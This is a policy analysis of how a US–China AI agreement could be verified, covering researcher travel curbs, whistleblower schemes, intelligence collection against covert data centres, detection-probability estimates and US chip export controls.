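China has restricted foreign travel by some of its AI researchers, even though no AI agreement is in place yet. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some top researchers had also been asked to hand their passports to their employers.

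*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had already stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company founded in China, from leaving the country. In April, the government had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus.

The rules have since become stricter. From July, China restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that in September China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to "industrial or technological security". Later that month, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip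 executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

Bloomberg's accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whom the travel limits cover. The limits appear intended to stop knowledge from reaching the United States. They apply to well-known companies doing lawful work, so they do little to identify someone in a covert project. A sudden restriction on a group of researchers who had previously travelled freely might be more revealing, but Beijing reportedly plans to keep adding names anyway.

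Travel limits also cut off informal contact, which can help outsiders judge what a country can do. In 1945 many Western politicians and military officers thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb. Many scientists knew better, according to The New York Review of Books, because they had met Soviet physicists before Stalin's purges made such contact almost impossible in 1937.

### How staff could report a violation

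An AI agreement could give monitors more direct access to staff. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, as well as interviews in which employees might accidentally reveal a violation. Both would work alongside intelligence agencies, which can recruit agents without the other state's consent.

Many kinds of employee could know about a violation. Engineers would know about a forbidden training run at a declared site. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, guards, maintenance workers, chip and electricity suppliers, finance staff and the officials who ordered it. Splitting the project among many small sites would make it harder to see from above, but would probably involve more of these people.

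Employees would need a safe way to report. A state might film them at work or tamper with their computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors keep a secure building near the company's offices. The agreement would require the company to send relevant employees there regularly. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had made a report. Very large companies, such as TSMC with its roughly 100,000 employees, would send only the most relevant staff.

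During a visit, an employee could use a computer to read what the company had declared about the employee's own work. Representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing the screen. The employee would not need to know that the company had broken the agreement. For example, an engineer who had spent March training a large language model might find that the company had declared that work as weather simulations.

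Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and financial rewards. US senators want similar financial rewards for reports of smuggled chips. Monitors could discourage false allegations by paying only after they had confirmed a claim independently. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what monitors could ask, and employees could tell their employer if monitors pressed them for more.

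This system would work best at declared companies, because a state would not send the staff of a hidden site to meet monitors. But regular meetings would give monitors a list of experienced staff, and the monitors could ask why someone had stopped coming. Colleagues could also report that the company had left people off the list. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a state could limit the secret to a small group of loyal, closely watched people.

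### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose 200 people know about a covert project, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 = 63%

That is below the 73 per cent needed to break even in the earlier starting case. Reaching 73 per cent would take about 261 insiders. The chance of a report within six months is only 39 per cent. The table shows how the yearly chance varies with the number of insiders and their willingness to report.

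| Insiders | Each has a 0.5% chance | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |

The 63 per cent figure is probably too high for a determined state, because vetting can remove the people most likely to talk. Suppose 10 of the 200 people each have a 10 per cent chance of reporting and the other 190 would never do so. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one report is 65 per cent. If vetting replaces eight of those ten with people who would never report, the chance of at least one report falls to 19 per cent.

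Fear can also affect everyone at once, so insiders' decisions are not independent. Suppose security is equally likely to be strict enough to silence everybody or loose enough to leave each person with a 1 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's average chance is again 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report is only 43 per cent. Travel limits on family members could add to this fear, because an insider who fled might have to leave them behind.

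Monitors also have to believe the report. In October 1941 a Soviet spy passed Moscow a secret British study, the MAUD report, which found an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, apparently suspected the study was disinformation. If monitors acted on only half of all genuine reports, the 63 per cent chance in the example would fall to 39 per cent.

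The Soviet bomb project shows the danger of relying on headcount alone to expose a secret project. It involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, Holloway told the Nuclear Museum. If each had an independent one in 100,000 chance of informing Washington in a given year, at least one report that year would have been almost certain. Yet the United States had very little information about the project's progress in the late 1940s, according to Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Most of these people were miners and construction workers who would have known little about the bomb, and some were prisoners. Washington learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, from a new long-range detection system, but a covert AI project would produce no explosion for such a system to detect.

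### If AI does more of the research

Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed to develop AI. If AI systems replaced 150 of the 200 insiders, the yearly chance of a report would fall from 63 to 22 per cent, even if the remaining 50 were no more loyal than before. It would also be harder to notice 50 researchers disappearing from public life than 200.

It is unclear how soon this could happen. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's 2026 benchmark results differ on whether progress has recently sped up. Benchmarks measure how well models perform set tasks, not how many people a covert project could do without, and a company's tests of its own models deserve particular caution.

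Some people would still have to know about a hidden project that replaced its researchers with AI. Baker and colleagues expect that such a project might keep human leaders and supervisors, and workers to build and maintain its data centres. Automated researchers would also need chips, so replacing staff could make the project easier to find by its hardware and power use.

AI systems might report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating state could remove this training, but the people who did so would know about the violation. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of research, developers could probably make current systems refuse to break international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

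### The risk to innocent researchers

Tracking researchers means collecting information about the jobs, travel and contacts of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If a government tracked 20,000 researchers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year, it would put 200 innocent people under suspicion each year, as many as work on the covert project in the example.

Governments have made serious mistakes of this kind. In 1950 Soviet authorities sentenced a group of geologists to 10 to 25 years in labour camps for supposedly hiding mineral deposits during the search for uranium in Siberia, then cleared them in 1954 for lack of evidence. In the United States, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 with concealing ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. The case was part of the Justice Department's China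 Initiative, which the department ended in 2022 after critics said it had unfairly cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them, and prefer interviews with a narrow, agreed scope. Such limits would protect employees who meet monitors under an agreement, but not researchers whom a foreign government secretly watches.

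## Pointing intelligence agencies at AI compute

Intelligence agencies can watch chips, buildings and researchers without the other state's permission, so a government that suspected a covert AI project would probably turn to them first. They have no public record of finding such a project, but they have spent decades looking for hidden nuclear programmes.

### What agencies found and missed in nuclear programmes

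As a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build a bomb. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks such promises, inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and reported no violation. Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. One of their methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method as inefficient after the Second World War, and few Western analysts were looking for it. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its list of bombing targets, but inspectors later found more than 20. The magnets were discovered that summer, about nine years after the enrichment work began, when a defector had described them and inspectors had photographed lorries carrying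 them away.

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, only once, in 1990, and only about 90 grams. The element americium builds up in plutonium after separation, so chemists can tell when the separation took place. The inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years. The United States also gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the photographs to its governing board and demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA and the United States had exposed the false declaration in less than a year, but the inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had.

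Western agencies did better with Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which they found while Iran was still building it. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently because it realised that the plant had been discovered. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later. Fordow did not start enriching uranium for another two years.

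In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite mistake. It judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because Iraq was buying aluminium tubes that might have been usable in machines for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

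We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because programmes that nobody ever found are missing from the record. But the cases suggest that agencies see more in countries they already suspect. Iraq's programme surprised them in 1991, whereas they had studied Iran closely for years before they announced Fordow. They already study China's AI industry in the same way.

Intelligence agencies would have less time to detect a secret AI project than a secret nuclear one, and fewer traces to look for. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow took years to build, while xAI's Colossus 2 data centre went from cleared land to first operations in under eight months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. About half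 of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. Agencies therefore have a much better chance of catching a large training run than of catching the research behind it.

### The 1972 rule against interference

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of checking compliance, for example by blinding its satellites, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I, signed the same day, to New START in 2010 contain similar protection.

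The rule didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices, so both could go on building submarines under a roof. This exemption led to a dispute in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over missile silos while they worked on them. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles went further. For a few years, each side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of certain missile garages and leave the missiles in view of satellites for 12 hours.

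An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement at declared sites. Monitors might ask an operator to shut down a data centre for a few hours, then use an infrared satellite to check that the building had cooled. This would help confirm what the building was, but it would not help find data centres that monitors had not thought to ask about.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and other researchers, borrows the ABM Treaty's wording. The United States and China would each check compliance through their own intelligence services, alongside a shared technical body. The draft's definition of national technical means does not cover human spies, so either state could arrest the other's agents without breaking the rule.

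The ban on deliberate concealment would also be harder to apply to AI. Data centres are normally indoors, and a state could say it had put one underground to protect it from bombs. Negotiators would need to list the forbidden practices, such as disguising cooling equipment or sending waste heat into a river to hide it from satellites.

### How nuclear inspectors use intelligence

The IAEA has no spies, so it depends on governments for secret information. After the surprise in Iraq, its board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could use such information and demand access to undeclared places. The agency compares a tip with what the state has declared, with its own inspection results and with public sources such as scientific papers. It then asks the state for an explanation and, if the answer doesn't satisfy it, for access. If inspectors find their own evidence, they can report that without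 mentioning the original source.

Using information from several governments makes the International Atomic Energy Agency less dependent on any one of them. The agency's 2011 report on Iran's past weapons work drew on information from more than ten countries.

Governments can wait too long to share what they know. Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria in September 2007, but the United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA its evidence that the building had held a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors still found particles of uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Inspectors who reached an emptied data centre would be worse off. They might find cables and cooling equipment, but no residue would show which model the chips had trained.

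IFP recommends that US agencies track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. An AI agreement would need a body to receive this information, and inspectors with enough technical knowledge to test it. The IAEA also routinely compares nuclear plants with their design drawings. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

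### Satellites

Government satellites could search for data centres that public researchers have no reason to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily ordinary-looking sites of different sizes would stand out, focusing on their cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
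| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | Small outdoor units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. This rests largely on one test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but think a state that carefully concealed its sites might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place.

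Building a data centre underground would hide it from most cameras. Scher and Thiergart say other sensors can detect digging but may not be able to distinguish a data centre from a bunker or a railway tunnel. An underground site also wouldn't have to draw on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s.

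To use satellites well, agencies would have to photograph likely areas every few weeks, which would leave less satellite time for missile bases and ports. They would also need image analysts who can tell a chiller from a generator. They would have to start looking for buried sites early, because the excavation is easier to see than the finished building.

### Intercepted communications

Messages between the people who run a data centre might reveal who is using it and what for, which satellite images can't show. IFP wants the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and other US agencies to direct more of their collection at Chinese regulators, AI executives, research leaders and chip companies. It also lists as targets the computer systems of AI developers and of the firms that maintain those systems.

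Such access takes time to build, so agencies would need to choose their targets well before an agreement came into force. They would also need analysts who read Chinese and understand AI training. An analyst reading an intercepted order for 3,000 network switches, for example, would need to know how many chips the switches could connect.

A careful project could keep its computers off the internet and its staff off their phones. Interception might then work better against its suppliers, who have other customers and less reason for secrecy. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate this method's chance of success because it depends heavily on what the other side does to hide.

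### Human sources

An informant inside a project could explain what a building in satellite photographs is for. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) doubts that American case officers, who recruit and run agents, are ready for this work. Mulligan, now a RAND researcher, was a CIA case officer himself. Headquarters can send officers requests about a specialised technology, but this works poorly for a field that changes as fast as AI. An officer who hears something important by chance may not recognise it, and so won't report it.

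Mulligan recommends basic AI training for all case officers, along with regularly updated lists of what the government wants to know. His own list includes chip supply chains, the performance of the most advanced models and the evasion of export controls. Technical experts at headquarters could handle the details. He argues that officers should also learn why AI researchers might talk to them, since many have mixed feelings about their work and some would care more about safety than about money or which country wins.

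AI makes these sources harder to meet. Security services used to need teams of people to follow one suspected spy. Software can now search stored camera footage, recognise faces and detect that a stranger visited the same park bench a week after an American diplomat did. AI also makes false sources more convincing. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a steady supply of secrets, along with documents and photographs to support them.

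### Financial and customs records

A large project has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, and each payment may leave a record. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching purchases of raw materials and data centre components as well as chips. Suppliers of specialised cooling or networking equipment may know about a site that chip sales don't reveal. Scher adds that payments could reveal rented chips or unusual hiring.

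*AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a monitoring system modeled on anti-money-laundering checks. The system would track key points in the supply of AI infrastructure for signs that someone was preparing a large training run. The comparison is useful because banks also look for patterns across many payments that seem harmless individually. Unlike banks, however, sellers of data-center chillers have no legal duty to report suspicious transactions.

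Public data already allow a rough estimate of the most AI chips a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which about 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips have a known corporate owner. They expect further work to account for much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million as the approximate upper limit for a single hidden cluster. That would still be far more than many covert projects need.

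Agencies could narrow the gap if they had sales records from Nvidia, server makers and distributors, and if someone compared these with customs and bank data. Companies may be reluctant to give intelligence agencies their customers' names, especially if foreign buyers might find out. A legal duty to report sales to BIS would leave companies less choice, so agencies would get more complete records.

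### What IFP and CNAS propose

The monitoring of foreign compute that IFP recommends would use all four kinds of intelligence. IFP recommends it partly because the special chips and meters may not be ready when governments want an agreement, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Governments would then have to rely heavily on their intelligence agencies.

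IFP also wants the NSA, the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to combine their work on Chinese technology in one organisation, with shared leadership and computer systems. Analysts there and at other agencies would see all the raw intercepts and agents' reports on the subject, and outside AI specialists would help interpret them. The White House would order these changes in a classified memorandum. Wider access would help analysts connect clues from different sources, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak the intelligence.

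CNAS made a narrower proposal in June 2025, aimed at chip smuggling. It suggested that the Director of National Intelligence make export controls a top priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks subjects for US agencies to collect information on. The director and the Commerce Secretary would also create a joint team of analysts to pass leads to BIS. CNAS supported the White House's request to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million, since BIS needs enough staff to follow up on those leads. The plan could help find diverted Nvidia chips, but it would do much less about chips that China makes itself.

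US intelligence agencies show some signs of paying more attention to Chinese AI. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly in September 2026 that information held by Chinese AI and chip companies could count as intelligence for his agency. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and was criticising Ellis, but it also quoted The New York Times as calling such openness rare. In March, the US intelligence community's threat assessment described China as the most capable competitor in AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

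The agencies are also reorganising. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* describes changes to the CIA's technology offices and a planned NSA centre for AI, part of a new structure that should be fully working in January 2027. These changes follow a June 2026 memorandum in which the president told agencies to adopt AI faster in their own work. Using AI to sort intercepts might help agencies count another country's chips, but it is a different task.

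There is no public sign that any agency has set up the organisation that IFP wants or the joint team that CNAS suggested, though agencies may be doing some of this work in secret. However, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Countering such theft is a related task that agencies have worked on for much longer.

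### How weak signals combine

Suppose satellites have a 30 per cent chance of finding a project in time, intercepts 30 per cent and human sources 40 per cent. If the three work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 71%

This is just short of the 73 per cent needed in the earlier starting case. Adding a fourth independent channel, such as financial records, with only a 10 per cent chance of success would raise the total to 74 per cent.

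A single good cover story could defeat satellites, intercepts and human sources at once. A state might place its project inside a real military computing centre, which would explain the building, the encrypted messages and the secretive staff. Suppose half of all covert projects have a cover story this good and escape all three channels. To keep their average success rates, satellites and intercepts would each have to catch 60 per cent of the other half, and human sources 80 per cent. The chance that at least one channel finds a project would then be only 48 per cent. In the worst case, satellites and intercepts find only projects that human sources would have found anyway, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

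Signals can also combine to strengthen a suspicion about a particular building. In the earlier example of a satellite search, only 4 per cent of the buildings that set off an alarm were covert sites. Suppose analysts then intercept a message that is ten times as likely to come from a covert site as from an innocent one. The chance that the building is covert rises to 31 per cent. If they also find a suspicious payment that is five times as likely at a covert site, the chance rises to 69 per cent. That would justify an inspection, but hardly sanctions.

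The second step is valid only if the payment is independent evidence. If analysts learned of it from the person who sent the message, both clues might be false for the same reason. American claims in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying. An agency that combined its sources would need to know where each report first came from, which is difficult when agencies hide their sources from one another. IFP's proposal to share raw reports would help.

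### Proving a violation without exposing the source

An agency may be sure of a violation but unable to reveal its evidence. If it publishes an intercepted message, the other side learns which line is insecure and stops using it. Exposing an informant could get the informant killed, and would also weaken later monitoring. In the example above, a government that gave up its human sources to prove one violation would have only a 51 per cent chance of catching the next project.

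A government could look for public evidence of the same facts, such as commercial satellite images or customs entries. It could also give the lead to inspectors and let them find their own proof, as the IAEA does. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No member has used this power. Governments may be unwilling to risk a public search that finds nothing, or to prompt a search of their own sites in return.

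A government can publish real evidence and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the UN Security Council. The recordings and pictures were real, but his conclusions about Iraqi weapons were mostly wrong.

### Political pressure on findings

A government that dislikes the agreement could press its analysts to find violations, while one that values good relations with Beijing could press them to wait for better evidence. Analysts who know what their superiors hope to hear can also adjust their judgements without being ordered to.

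Lowering the standard of evidence might not improve deterrence. Suppose analysts under pressure accuse more readily, so that they catch 80 per cent of covert projects instead of 71 per cent, but also falsely accuse a compliant state 20 per cent of the time. Those false accusations would raise the break-even detection rate in the starting case to 81 per cent, so cheating would still be worthwhile.

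Some safeguards are fairly simple. Agencies can record disagreements, as they did over Iraq's aluminium tubes, and put them where leaders will read them. A second team with no role in policy can review the evidence before any accusation. Neither safeguard would stop a determined president, but other governments could ask to see the objections before agreeing to sanctions.

### Agencies that also steal and sabotage

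Access that helps an agency check an AI developer could also help it steal from that developer. A hacker inside a company's network may be able to read its training records and copy its models. Spying on the targets IFP lists would support verification, but China would have good reason to treat intrusions into its companies as theft, particularly after Ellis described the two countries' competition as economic.

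China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, has a similar mixture of tasks. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that the ministry has made advanced AI chips a top priority and, according to officials, set up a team that helps Chinese firms acquire or smuggle them. Under an agreement, the same ministry might have to judge whether the United States was keeping its promises about chips.

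A state that expects spying, sabotage or bombing may hide a lawful data centre, and its secrecy would then look like evidence of cheating. There are precedents for all three. American agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for spying, as US officials later admitted to reporters. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged enrichment machines in Iran, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

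An agreement could protect satellites and other distant sensors, as the ABM Treaty did, and ban both sides from breaking into computer systems that run AI. The ban would be hard to enforce, and it would rule out the method most likely to show what the chips were doing. Inspectors with limited access could recover some of that information.

Defences against theft could also lead to false accusations of cheating. IFP wants US agencies to help AI companies mislead foreign spies, for example with false information. If Chinese spies stole a false document about a huge training run, China's analysts might report it as a violation. A government that used such tricks would need something like an inspection to show that the document was false.

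### Whether China could check the United States

An agreement would have to reassure both sides, so China's intelligence services would need a good chance of catching a covert American project. They would start with some advantages. Public sources reveal much more about American data centres than about Chinese ones, China has its own satellites, and its spies already target American AI developers.

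Locating a data centre does not show who uses it. Epoch AI has warned, as 404 Media reports, that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave this unclear, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret deals. A covert American project could therefore use a well-known commercial building. It could also use a classified military site, where Chinese analysts would struggle to tell forbidden work from ordinary defence work.

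China would find it harder than the United States to track chips. The United States can demand records from Nvidia and ask allied governments for help with TSMC and ASML, while China has no such power over these companies. China would also have much more compute to count. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, a counting error of 1 per cent could hide five times as much compute. The United States would, in turn, have difficulty tracking Chinese-made chips.

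Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders also have limited knowledge of what Chinese AI can do, because China runs models it has not released. IFP notes that the United States and China both use large amounts of compute in third countries. Each would therefore need to watch data centres in places such as Malaysia, where neither controls the records.

Each side must believe it could catch the other cheating in time, though the two don't need identical methods. If American agencies had a 71 per cent chance of detecting cheating and Chinese ones only 50 per cent, Beijing might demand inspections and sales records to make up the difference. Washington would then have to decide how much of its lead to expose.

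## US chip controls as a way to withhold hardware

Spies and inspectors deter a covert AI project only if they are likely to find it in time. Denying hardware also limits projects that nobody finds, because a project with fewer chips can do less. The United States designed its chip controls to stay ahead of China, not to enforce an agreement, but they are the most informative case of what denying hardware can do.

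### From the first controls to the H200

The first controls, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A year later BIS extended them to Chinese companies abroad, so selling a chip to a Beijing company's Singapore office requires a licence, just as sending one to Beijing does. BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

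US policy on chip exports changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then lifted the block. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, according to an IFP estimate quoted in Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025).

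BIS set the terms in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main ones:

- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips;
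- the chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

The cap would fall as American buyers moved on to newer chips. Nvidia could send China 200,000 H200s if it shipped 400,000 to American customers, but only 25,000 if American sales fell to 50,000.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and other chips of the same generation. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

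Beijing had already blocked most of the chips itself. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so these chips amounted to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of the total compute smuggled into China through 2025.

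### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. According to IFP, the White House claims that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP considers the best current Chinese model, on Nvidia GB300 chips rented in Thailand. An interim BIS rule has restricted such rentals since 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

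The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) (National Law Review, 2026). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule applies equally to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

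TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold works out as follows:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s. A chip two and a half times as fast would reach it at about 300.

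Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 600 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. That is about 9.5 million TPP, so the rule does not apply. If the customer later increases the rental to 900, the total is 14.2 million and the data centre needs permission from BIS, even though no chip has moved. An owner cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips across several sites that work as one, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together.

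Sellers must identify the data centre's customers and obtain records of its checks on them, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows a licence is necessary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers, if someone files a report with BIS.

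Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but points out that the rule does not explain how BIS will decide. The rule also does not make clear what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending when the 90 days run out.

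The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there without a licence if the parties file monthly reports. Each report must identify the parties, the destination and the number and type of chips. These reports would help with a chip ledger, though they don't show whether the chips stayed where they were sent.

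Under the rule, chip factories also now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the company that designed them. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a front company in a third country, a gap that IFP had criticised.

Enforcement will depend heavily on honest records because a site with 758 H100s would be hard to spot by satellite. At the ratios used earlier, it would need only about 1.4 MW. The threshold also allows a good deal of research, since Scher found that many new AI techniques take only a few chips to develop.

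### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

A future administration could reverse the November rule as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Two bills would write parts of the policy into law. Congressional leaders have cleared both bills and the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed in early December 2026.

In January 2026 a House committee approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act that sets two thresholds for chips' computing power, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Chips above the lower threshold would need an export licence, and those above the higher one could not go to China. Congress could also block individual licences by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so in practice Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

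Two reports agree that the bill would also restrict remote access, but they differ on how long its chip ban would last. Eastland says it would last at least 18 months for chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would ban the most advanced chips permanently. Under a permanent ban, a president could not offer China those chips as part of an AI agreement. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the January version partly because he thought it would limit Trump's ability to bargain with China.

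The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, mainly the deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories use to make AI chips. The United States and its allies still allow some of these older machines into China, and the act would require controls covering the whole country. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. If that failed, the United States would impose the controls on foreign companies itself.

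An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. According to Eastland, the companies would now need American permission instead. This could give Washington more leverage than a ban, because Washington could withdraw permission after a violation. China can stockpile lithography machines, but they need regular maintenance to keep producing at full capacity.

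### What four years of controls have achieved

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. It credits the controls with both leads. It estimates that the American lead in producing compute is larger, at 50 to 100 times. IFP argues that China has narrowed the gap to about ten times in the compute it can use through licensed purchases, smuggling, orders placed through third countries and renting.

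IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could increase the US compute advantage to more than 100-fold, but it expects this to add only "several months" to the lead in models. It cites an American industry estimate that preventing adversarial distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, might add about seven more months. In IFP's best case, all its proposals together would produce a lead of more than two years.

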